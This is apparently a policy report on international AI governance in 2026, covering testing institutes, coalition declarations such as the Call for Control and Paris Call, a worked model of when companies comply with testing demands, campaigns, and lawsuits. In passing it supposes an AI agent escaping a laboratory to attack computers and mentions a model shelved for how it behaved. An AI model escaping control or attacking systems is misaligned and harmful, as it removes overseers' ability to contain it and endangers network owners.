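The guide leaves out tests of agents, safeguards and tendencies, which have most influenced release decisions. For example, AISI found GPT-5's weaknesses by testing its safeguards, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members will focus particularly on agents in their next guidance. It also summarises a paper by the French institute that comes closest to linking tests with decisions. The institute advises first establishing who will use a result, for what decision, and which findings would change the next step.

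### How far the United States still takes part

The United States helped lead the Network's first exercise but did not take part in the second or third. It was still on the membership list in July 2026, and its standards agency, NIST, had announced the February practices on its website in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

The other members also used American work. The teams in the hacking exercise used code that CAISI had written for one of the two sets. The July guide builds mainly on a NIST document and recommends a joint paper by AISI and CAISI on analysing test logs. By mid-2026 the United States was still a member, but it had stayed out of two joint exercises in a row.

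The American centre's role since then is harder to establish because, according to ABC News, it had stopped publishing its research by November. Membership did not guarantee cooperation over models, because in September the US government asked companies to let it test new models before AISI did.

### Britain and Canada

In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security first announced in May 2024. The text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted, commits them to work on security standards that each can recognise and to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

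The most important addition is a plan to share sensitive information through the secure channels of the Five Eyes, the two governments' intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This could let AISI warn Canada about a dangerous capability without publishing the details. But the agreement does not mention access to unreleased models, and "explore" is a weak commitment. AISI might still need a company's consent before telling Canada what it found in confidential testing.

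### China outside the Network

China is not a member of the Network and has proposed a separate World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue for a system centred on the United Nations and list the Network among American initiatives. They wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing.

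Researchers do work together across this divide. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led that report and its 2026 successor with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The successor, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), calls for coordinated safety tests whose results others can compare and review, which is close to the Network's own aim. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution contributed, but none of the Network's institutes is listed as a contributor. The writers also spoke for themselves, not for their governments. The report is good evidence that Chinese and Western experts want similar things from testing, but much weaker evidence of official cooperation.

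China's absence from the Network matters least for open models, because any member can download and test one without asking the Chinese government, as AISI did with GLM-5.2. Members cannot do this with a Chinese model before its release, and the Network gives them no way to learn of an accident inside a Chinese laboratory.

### What sharing methods can achieve

Shared methods are most useful once a model is available to everyone. Other institutes can then repeat AISI's published tests and check its findings. Small institutes also get tested software and translations that they could not afford to produce alone. Tests at this stage come too late to influence the release, but a government can still warn people who run computer networks or press the company for stronger safeguards.

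To compare test results before a model is released, institutes need to share code and logs as well as agree on a method. The American and Singaporean mathematics scores became consistent only after the teams had exchanged both. If CAISI tested a model in a classified facility and gave its allies only a score, they could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or faulty marking software.

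Members could get around part of this problem by sharing tests instead of models. An institute without access to a model could send its test to one that has access, which would run it and return the logs with dangerous details removed. The third exercise showed that institutes can use one another's code, and Canada's institute has already argued for openness about methods combined with "selective disclosure" of sensitive material. The company and the government with access would probably both have to agree.

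## Coalitions of governments: what they have agreed and what gives them leverage

Governments also act together to get better terms from AI companies, because a company that can ignore one small country may not want to lose twenty countries as customers. In 2026, two groups of governments published joint declarations on frontier AI. The G7 also discussed the subject but did not agree on a text, and Britain wants to raise it at the G20 in 2027. None of these efforts has yet produced a binding rule.

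### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in mid-June 2026. On the last day, at a meeting that included AI executives, President Emmanuel Macron urged the rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together, according to an Associated Press story carried by WGAU (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar appeal, calling for an "international forum" where countries could draw up rules, and said safety should not be left to technology companies.

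Five days earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, so the other six governments had just learned that it could cut off their citizens' access in an evening. Macron said he wanted to keep such systems away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten cybersecurity or society. cash.ch's *G7-Gipfel* reports that he expected some democracies to start building a cooperation platform for setting common standards within months.

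The G7 leaders did not agree on a joint declaration at Evian, according to Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards*, so the summit created no obligations. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, asked for closer cooperation with the United States, whose strengths she considered complementary to Europe's. The G7's digital ministers had issued a declaration on 29 May, but it covered digital technology in general and focused on economic growth.

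European governments have since made smaller agreements. On 17 July, France and Germany announced a partnership on AI security and development, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

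### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a wider appeal on 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Støre told the Norwegian outlet VG that they were responding to worries that AI companies' own representatives had expressed, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

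*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains separate requests to companies, governments and the UN. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise. UN members should explore a new institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

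Several news reports said that 22 countries had signed. In fact 22 leaders signed, two of them from Finland, and one was von der Leyen. That makes 20 countries plus the European Commission:

- Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland and Kazakhstan;
- Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

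By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The statement is still open to other leaders.

The group includes countries that are not democracies. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are monarchies where voters cannot remove the ruler, and outside observers have never judged a national election in Kazakhstan free and fair. Stubb and Støre wanted as many signatures as possible, eventually including those of the United States and China, so requiring signatories to be democracies would have worked against that goal.

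The countries with the most control over frontier AI did not join. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those absent from the launch. Italy and Poland were also absent. No signatory was home to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so none could regulate any of these companies as their home government.

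Britain's absence is surprising, because its government says much the same about frontier AI and has the best-known testing institute. One possible reason is that AISI had just missed a model from Anthropic and ministers were trying not to annoy Washington. That is a guess, and Burnham may have preferred to keep his own proposal for the G20.

The Call sets no deadlines or penalties. It also creates no agency and names no capability threshold, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It does not say who would make testing "mandatory". Companies can drop tests they impose on themselves, so the requirement would have little force until a legislature acts. The organisers deliberately did not ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). This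 probably made the text easier to sign. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, could support it while saying that his country wanted to use AI for its own benefit, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thought the leaders were focusing on the wrong thing. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He said Europe and the United States could act at once by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions.

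Spielkamp has a good case against the European signatories. Eight of the 20 countries are in the EU, where the Commission has been able to restrict a dangerous model since August. They did not need the UN's help to use that power. But European investigators cannot inspect a laboratory in China, and Spielkamp's alternative does not help Kenya or Singapore, which cannot rely on Brussels to enforce rules for them.

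### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a narrower membership than the September text but is more detailed, and companies signed it alongside governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control.

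The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society and research bodies also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. These lists date from the day of the meeting, and the organisers are still adding names.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and set up a public collection of them. They mentioned the Network of institutes as one way to make results comparable.

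ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) summarises the further duties developers took on. They would report publicly on their models' capabilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build ways to shut them down. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Everyone would improve early warnings about serious incidents. The signatories promised only to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, which is weaker than the institution the September group wanted UN members to explore.

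The Élysée's official version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the tasks that need immediate results, along with transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The official Canadian version leaves verification out. The difference may be an editing slip, but verification is the hardest item on the list and the one that companies and governments would find most intrusive.

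The Paris Call cites safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so the French presidency was stretching when it called the text the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. The Seoul commitments also went further in one respect, because each company promised to define a level of risk it would not accept and not to deploy a model it could not keep below that level. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the Paris Call has no shared risk limits and lacks teeth.

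Google and Meta had signed in Seoul but did not sign in Paris. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part but were not listed as signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

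The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, but the companies agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. This mostly repeats their duty to obey the AI Act in Europe, and it requires almost nothing in the United States, where no federal authority has set such standards for frontier models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* concluded that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

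The Paris Call could still change how companies behave. If OpenAI and Anthropic published their evaluations in a standard format, an outsider could compare their models without first working out how each company ran its tests. The promise also gives critics something specific to check in 2027, though a company that breaks it risks only embarrassment.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The group's members include the United States, China, India, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the European Union and the African Union. Burnham wants to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda and reach a compact on frontier AI, using AISI's expertise to help develop international standards. Støre had also asked for the British presidency to take up AI, because he considers the G7 and G20 more focused than the UN.

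| Effort | Governments behind it | Main demand | Deadline | Penalty | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 at Evian, June 2026 | No joint text; Macron spoke of a platform of democracies | Common standards, including for cybersecurity | Work to start within months | None | China is not in the G7 |
| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | 20 countries and the European Commission, then 21 | Testing, shared incident reports, a possible UN institution | None | None | US, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
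| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries, with ten companies | Common evaluations, published results, shutdown mechanisms | None | None | US, China, Britain, Japan; also Google and Meta |
| G20 compact, planned for 2027 | None yet | Still to be negotiated | Britain's presidency in 2027 | None yet | None yet |

The G20 is the only group in the table that includes both the United States and China. It works by consensus, so either could block a compact or weaken it until it required nothing. Britain may be a good host for the talks, since it has a respected institute and has not joined either of the 2026 declarations that the two powers stayed out of. But it depends on American companies for the models AISI tests, so it has little leverage over them.

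### What Washington and Beijing want

The American objection to global rules goes back at least to the AI summit that Macron hosted in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).

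Two days before Stubb and Støre launched their appeal, President Trump promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. His administration argues that global rules would mainly slow American companies, because they lead the field and outsiders could watch them more easily than Chinese ones. This argument has some merit, since an American company that ignored a treaty could face journalists, whistleblowers and lawsuits, while a laboratory in a more secretive country could cheat for longer. But that is a stronger reason to include verification in an agreement than to have no agreement.

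China says it wants global governance with the UN at its centre. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government opposed both exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. These objections are aimed at American export controls on chips, among other things. China would benefit from the global approach it proposes, since wide membership would dilute American influence and open rules on supply would bring it better chips. Its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization would also give it a body of its own design. China is absent from the Call for Control, which suggests that its support for the UN does not extend to every UN institution that others propose.

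The American and Chinese governments are more willing to talk to each other than to join someone else's declaration. On 20 September, the day before the Call for Control, their officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns and promised further talks. The channel would require no shared rules, so Trump could accept it while still objecting to regulation.

### Rival designs

People who want a coalition of governments disagree about what it is for, and therefore about who should join.

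Amodei has argued since 2024 for a coalition of democracies that gains and keeps a lead in AI. Members would secure their chip supply, share the benefits of powerful AI with one another, and deny adversaries advanced chips and chip-making equipment. More countries would join in exchange for a share of the benefits, and eventually even rivals might find it better to accept the coalition's terms than to go without. In July 2026 Amodei was still warning of authoritarian governments with "AI models that are more powerful than those built by the US", in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale copying of American models.

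This design assumes, plausibly, that if democracies lead by a year, they can spend some of that year on safety without losing. Amodei joined calls to slow AI development in September 2026, and a secure lead would make slowing down easier. But companies may use the lead to go faster, since each also wants to beat the others. The design also encourages China to build its own chips and gives it no reason to share news of an accident.

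The plan also assumes that the United States will treat other democracies as partners. It did not do so in June 2026, when the order against Anthropic's models applied to Canadians and Germans as much as to anyone else. An alliance that shares AI among democracies would need some guarantee that this won't happen again, and no American government has offered one.

Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, argues for wide membership and UN verification. The reasoning is that a country left out of the talks has no reason to accept the rules or admit inspectors. Rivals who would never trust each other's spies may trust a neutral body to check compliance. Small countries would also gain a vote on technology they cannot build.

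Stubb and Støre have compared their proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The IAEA's history shows how long such a body might take to set up and how little it could do alone. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 and it began work in 1957. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. AI would also be harder to inspect than enriched uranium, which inspectors can weigh, because someone can copy a model's weights onto a drive in hours and leave the original in place. Large clusters of chips are easier to count, so most plans for verification begin with them.

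*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that middle-sized countries build frontier models together. Its contributors include the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Mila, CeSIA and several German and Swedish universities. According to the Paris Peace Forum's (2025) summary, the paper argues that a few companies and countries control so much AI that others must pool their computing power, data and talent to protect their sovereignty, economies and security.

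The computing cost is less forbidding than it sounds. Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-run cluster might reach 40% of that:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

About 32,000 such chips could do this in 90 days. If each chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, the final run would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million, which a dozen governments could easily afford. The coalition would also have to pay for failed experiments, data, salaries and the computing power to serve users, and it would have to discover for itself many methods that American companies keep secret.

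A multinational laboratory would give its members a model that the US government could not switch off, although they would still run it mostly on American-designed chips. Their institutes could also test the model during training without asking a company's permission. But the laboratory would add another competitor at the frontier, and governments that had spent billions on their own model might be slower to admit that it was dangerous.

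The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop the race to superintelligence until developers could proceed safely. Members would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could still use existing AI. Members would also track chips and check how owners used them. MIRI calls for protective action against countries outside the agreement that try to build superintelligence, so the coalition would be defensive in roughly the way a military alliance is.

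MIRI concedes that its agreement would give up useful technology and America's lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. It also concedes that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the powers needed for enforcement could help an authoritarian government. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it considers the race worse, but anyone who thinks the danger is much lower will find them too great. A fixed limit on the size of training runs would also protect less as algorithms improved, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters.

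Amodei's plan and MIRI's differ most sharply over China, which Amodei sees as the main country to stay ahead of and MIRI considers essential to any workable agreement. Some experts who do not share all of MIRI's views also favour a deal with China modelled on nuclear arms control, with verification and mutual limits, according to Fortune (2026).

### What a coalition can threaten or offer

Market access is the most developed source of leverage. A company that wants European customers must obey the AI Act in all 27 EU countries, whether or not those countries' leaders signed anything in 2026. Macron hopes European rules will spread further, and says in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) that he will push Americans, Canadians and others to follow Europe's example.

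Closing a market to an AI company also hurts the company's customers there. If Europe barred the best coding model, European software companies would have to compete with American ones that still had it, and they would complain. A company will discount the threat of a ban if it expects ministers to give in. Open weights cause another problem, because even if a coalition stops a Chinese company from selling a model to hospitals, a hacker can still download it.

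Control over chip supply is more powerful but harder to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors. The Dutch and German governments both signed the Call for Control, and both have already joined American efforts to keep some of this equipment from China. Using this control against American companies would be harder, because ASML needs American parts and Europe relies on the United States for much else, including its defence. Withholding new machines would also take a long time to have an effect, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

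Countries with electricity and land can bargain over computing power. AI companies need sites for data centres, and Norway and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the Call, have attracted large projects. A host government could require a company to report big training runs or admit inspectors. A country that tries this alone may lose the data centre to a neighbour. If twenty countries set the same conditions, companies would find them harder to avoid, although the United States could still offer sites without those conditions.

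Governments also buy a lot of software. A coalition could agree that its ministries, schools and hospitals would use only models that an independent institute had tested. This wouldn't need a treaty or, in most countries, a new law, and once a government has refused a purchase, it cannot easily give in to complaints about it. The Pentagon used its buying power in the same way against a single company when it banned Anthropic. Public contracts are only a small part of most AI companies' sales, so this would put only mild pressure on many developers.

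Governments can gain leverage by offering companies expert testing. AISI has found flaws that companies missed, and a company benefits when someone finds a flaw before its customers do. A coalition could also promise a single test that all its members would accept, so developers wouldn't have to repeat similar work in each country. But companies can also hire private evaluators, and AISI's expertise was of little use in September, when the US government asked companies to make AISI wait.

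The United States has leverage over all these coalitions. Most of their members run businesses and public services on American models, and Washington could cut off access again. Any coalition that plans to exclude American companies from a market therefore has to consider what would happen if those companies or the US government withdrew access first.

### When does a company comply?

A coalition can use access to its market as a threat. Suppose a model earns $200 million a month, 30% of it inside the coalition, and the coalition requires a test that costs $20 million and delays the model's release everywhere by two months. If the company refuses, it can release the model at once but loses its customers in the coalition.

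If a model has a life of 12 months, a company that complies sells it for ten of them and earns 10 × $200 million − $20 million = $1,980 million. A company that leaves sells it for all 12 months but earns only $140 million a month, or $1,680 million in total, so complying earns more. If a newer model replaces it after six months, complying earns 4 × $200 million − $20 million = $780 million, which is less than the $840 million from leaving.

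To find the tipping point, let *R* be monthly revenue, *s* the coalition's share of it, *L* the model's life in months, *d* the delay and *c* the cost of the test. Complying earns *R*(*L* − *d*) − *c*, and leaving earns *R*(1 − *s*)*L*. Complying is better when:

*sL* > *d* + *c*/*R*

With these figures the right-hand side is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 months, and nearly all of that is the delay.

| Model's life | Complying earns | Leaving earns | Share of revenue the coalition needs |
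|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $180m | $420m | 70% |
| 6 months | $780m | $840m | 35% |
| 7 months | $980m | $980m | 30% |
| 12 months | $1,980m | $1,680m | 17.5% |

The top row is the most worrying because models are soon replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra after about three months. If every new model had to wait two months and each lasted three, the coalition would need most of the world's customers for its threat to work.

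Shortening the test is a better way for a coalition to increase its leverage than recruiting more members. If the test took one month, a developer whose model sells for six months would make $980 million by complying and $840 million by not complying. The coalition would then need to account for only about 18% of the developer's revenue to make complying worthwhile, down from 35%. It could shorten the test by preparing before a model arrives, or by testing an earlier version and then checking only what had changed. Making the test free would only reduce the required share from 35% to 33%.

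The coalition could also delay the release only inside its own borders. Over six months, a company that complied would earn $840 million elsewhere and $240 million in the coalition, less $20 million for the test, for a total of $1,060 million. It would earn only $840 million if it left, so almost any company would agree. Companies would have more reason to refuse a worldwide delay, but it would protect the members much better, since criminals elsewhere could otherwise use the untested model to attack computers inside the coalition.

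Among other simplifications, the example treats the two months of delay as months without income, when a company would normally keep selling its previous model. If that model earned $150 million a month, complying would bring in $1,080 million over six months, more than leaving would. But a company that left might still be allowed to sell the old model in the coalition. If it kept 30% of that model's revenue, it would earn another $270 million there, for a total of $1,110 million, and leaving would again bring in more. A coalition that wants its threat to work therefore has to decide whether to bar one model or the whole company.

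A company that waits may permanently lose customers to a rival, so the delay could cost it more than the revenue from the lost months. If the coalition applies the same test to every rival, though, much of that disadvantage disappears. The example also counts revenue but not the cost of running the model, and it assumes that the model will pass. A company that expects to fail would compare leaving with not being allowed to release the model at all.

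The example also gives no value to safety. A test that catches a serious flaw could spare the company a lawsuit and spare other people much worse harm. A company that looked only at the table would ignore most of that benefit, because most of it goes to people who are not its customers.

The developer's own government may restrict its choice. The US government could ask a company to refuse the test, much as it asked companies to keep models from AISI, or it could threaten the coalition with tariffs. For an American company, the president's anger might outweigh the coalition's 30%.

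### Is it better to leave rivals out?

Supporters of a small coalition say that a few countries that trust one another can agree quickly and share secrets. Critics reply that this is useless if the countries left out keep building dangerous models. The record so far does not fully support either side.

The G7 is as small and trusted as such groups get, but it could not produce a declaration in June. Its small size did not help because one member, the United States, had the most at stake and disagreed with the others. The six governments that signed in Paris agreed on more detailed duties than the 20 or so behind the Call for Control, while the 58 countries that reached an agreement in February 2025 settled on little more than principles. This pattern may not show that smaller groups get more done, because the governments in Paris had chosen to sign, so those most likely to object to the details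 had already left themselves out, and none of the six had to give up a company the size of OpenAI or Google.

Leaving out China matters less for some purposes than critics suggest. Market-access rules apply to any company that wants to sell, so a Chinese company selling in Europe must obey the AI Act even if China joins no coalition. If Chinese developers depend on following the Americans, as ChinaTalk estimates, an American slowdown would also slow them for a while, and a coalition could gain some time without Beijing. But it could not know how much, because it could not inspect Chinese laboratories, and its members would be under pressure to speed up at the first sign that China was catching up.

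The critics are right about a lasting limit on the most powerful models. No country will hold back for years on trust while a rival might be going ahead in secret. Such an agreement needs both the United States and China, and a way to check on each of them. None of the 2026 declarations comes close to that, and adding another 20 middle-sized countries to the Call for Control would not fix it.

The strongest argument for a small coalition is that some test results are too sensitive to share widely. Details of how a model broke into a hardened network would help an attacker, so AISI can reasonably give them to Canada through the Five Eyes and to few others. The 2026 declarations don't require signatories to be democracies, which could cause trouble when members share such results. Bahrain signed both, and a method for getting past a model's safeguards would be as useful to a government that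 spies on dissidents as to one that wants to protect its hospitals. The Paris signatories partly avoided the problem by promising to share only "non-sensitive findings" with everyone.

Early warnings need to be shared among the widest group of countries, including those that are not democracies, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory can attack computers anywhere and their owners need to know. Governments can tell each other what to fix without explaining how to carry out the attack, so they can exchange these warnings without much trust, and each has a selfish reason to take part.

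These jobs do not all need the same members. A few governments could share secret test results while a larger group agreed on conditions for selling models, and both could belong to a worldwide warning system. But separate groups can set conflicting standards, and a company could then choose the easiest test. Burnham's G20 would be a reasonable place to start the warning system, because it includes both the United States and China and would not have to agree on how much to regulate. If Washington and Beijing set up their own channel first, the governments that signed in New York and Paris would have to ask to join it.

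## How citizens, campaigns and courts influence deployment

Citizens take no part in the talks between governments, but they can vote, lobby legislators, and sue companies or campaign against them. A public coalition can almost never stop a model's deployment by itself, so it has to persuade a legislature, a judge or the company. Signatures and headlines are easy to count, but they show only that people spoke. A coalition has influenced a decision only if the outcome changed and probably wouldn't have changed without the campaign.

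### How New York's RAISE Act lost its ban

The RAISE Act began as a bill from two New York Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The campaign group Encode and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Technology trade associations and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, opposed it. They mainly argued that every state would write different rules. WYSU (2026) quotes an advertisement warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation".

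The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a large developer to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to amendments with much of their wording taken from California's SB 53.

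| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No ban; developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Largest fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Largest fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
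| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office |

New York would probably have had no frontier AI rules without the supporters' campaign, but the opponents removed the only clause that dealt directly with release. Some companies may have worked on both sides. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American research and campaign group, alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

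Public coalitions have more clearly succeeded in protecting state laws from Congress. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. The consumer group Public Citizen told senators that the plan would give big technology companies "effective immunity". The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, after what the AI Now Institute describes as a public outcry. That November, supporters proposed adding a similar measure to a defence bill. The California Attorney General (2025) joined a group of 36 attorneys general from both parties in opposing it, and Congress left it out.

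State officials were protecting their own powers, so campaigners cannot take all the credit. Still, a proposal that the industry and the White House both wanted failed twice. Blocking a bill in Congress is easier than passing one, which usually helps opponents of regulation but in these two cases helped its supporters.

### Open letters and their results

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, has organised several of the best-known statements on AI. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause giant AI experiments. FLI's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges that the letter "was not heeded". In autumn 2025 FLI called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. About 134,000 people have signed that call,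 according to FLI's website, but the leading companies are still trying to build superintelligence.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has fewer signatures but a more unusual coalition behind it. Bengio signed it, along with Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman. By July, about 900 other individuals and 313 organisations had signed. Dawn reported that labour unions and faith groups were part of the launch.

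The declaration contains 33 principles on subjects including human control, concentration of power and company accountability. The Future of Life Institute mentions three of the more specific demands: no legal personhood for AI, compulsory labels telling people whether they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. A legislature could enact each of these, but in the nine months after publication, nobody showed that the declaration had changed a law or a company's decision about a model.

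Its main result so far is the coalition itself. A Republican legislator who worries about looking anti-business can point to Bannon, and a Democrat can point to the unions. In September 2026, FLI's president went further in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), calling on every country to require licences both before companies develop a system and before they release it. He also called on governments to halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and to shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements.

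On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 80 people had signed it at launch, according to UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO*. Six days later, Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* counted more than 1,000. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists among the signatories the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading figure in the movement to speed up AI.

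The signatories accused Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while racing towards recursive self-improvement. Their most concrete evidence was that in February the company dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. They asked people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gather power in the name of the greater good. FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark, who signed, urged investors to think twice before buying.

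Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, in the largest share offering on record. The statement did not visibly hurt the sale, but it may yet influence people deciding whether to work for Anthropic, or legislators whom the company lobbies.

Critics got further a few weeks earlier with a narrower complaint about particular clauses of Anthropic's draft bill, which the company agreed to revise. Amodei also replied at length to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts that Amodei listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53. The two campaigns differ in many ways, but companies can change a clause more easily than they can accept that they are unsafe.

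One former employee's post on X attracted more attention than any of these letters. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. The post had over 170 million views within a week, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Three days after the post, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. The White House commitments followed later that month.

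Coxon said people listened because they had seen the summer's cyberattacks. The attacks probably contributed more to the commitments than the post did, though the post gave the chief executives a reason to speak that week. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

### The two lawsuits of November 2026

A judge can order a company to stop only if it has broken an existing law. Two lawsuits filed in San Francisco in November 2026 both rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Both also claim a public nuisance, which is something that harms a whole community's health, safety or use of property. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a traditional example.

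| | California's suit | The nonprofits' suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 16 November | 12 November |
| Plaintiffs | Attorney General Rob Bonta | Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI |
| Defendants | The OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division |
| Main accusation | OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public | The companies are building systems they admit they cannot control |
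| Order sought | Stop breaking the law, test and develop models safely, give up profits and pay penalties | Do not develop or deploy anything more capable than each company's best current model |
| Stage in early December | Complaint filed, claims untested | Complaint filed, claims untested |

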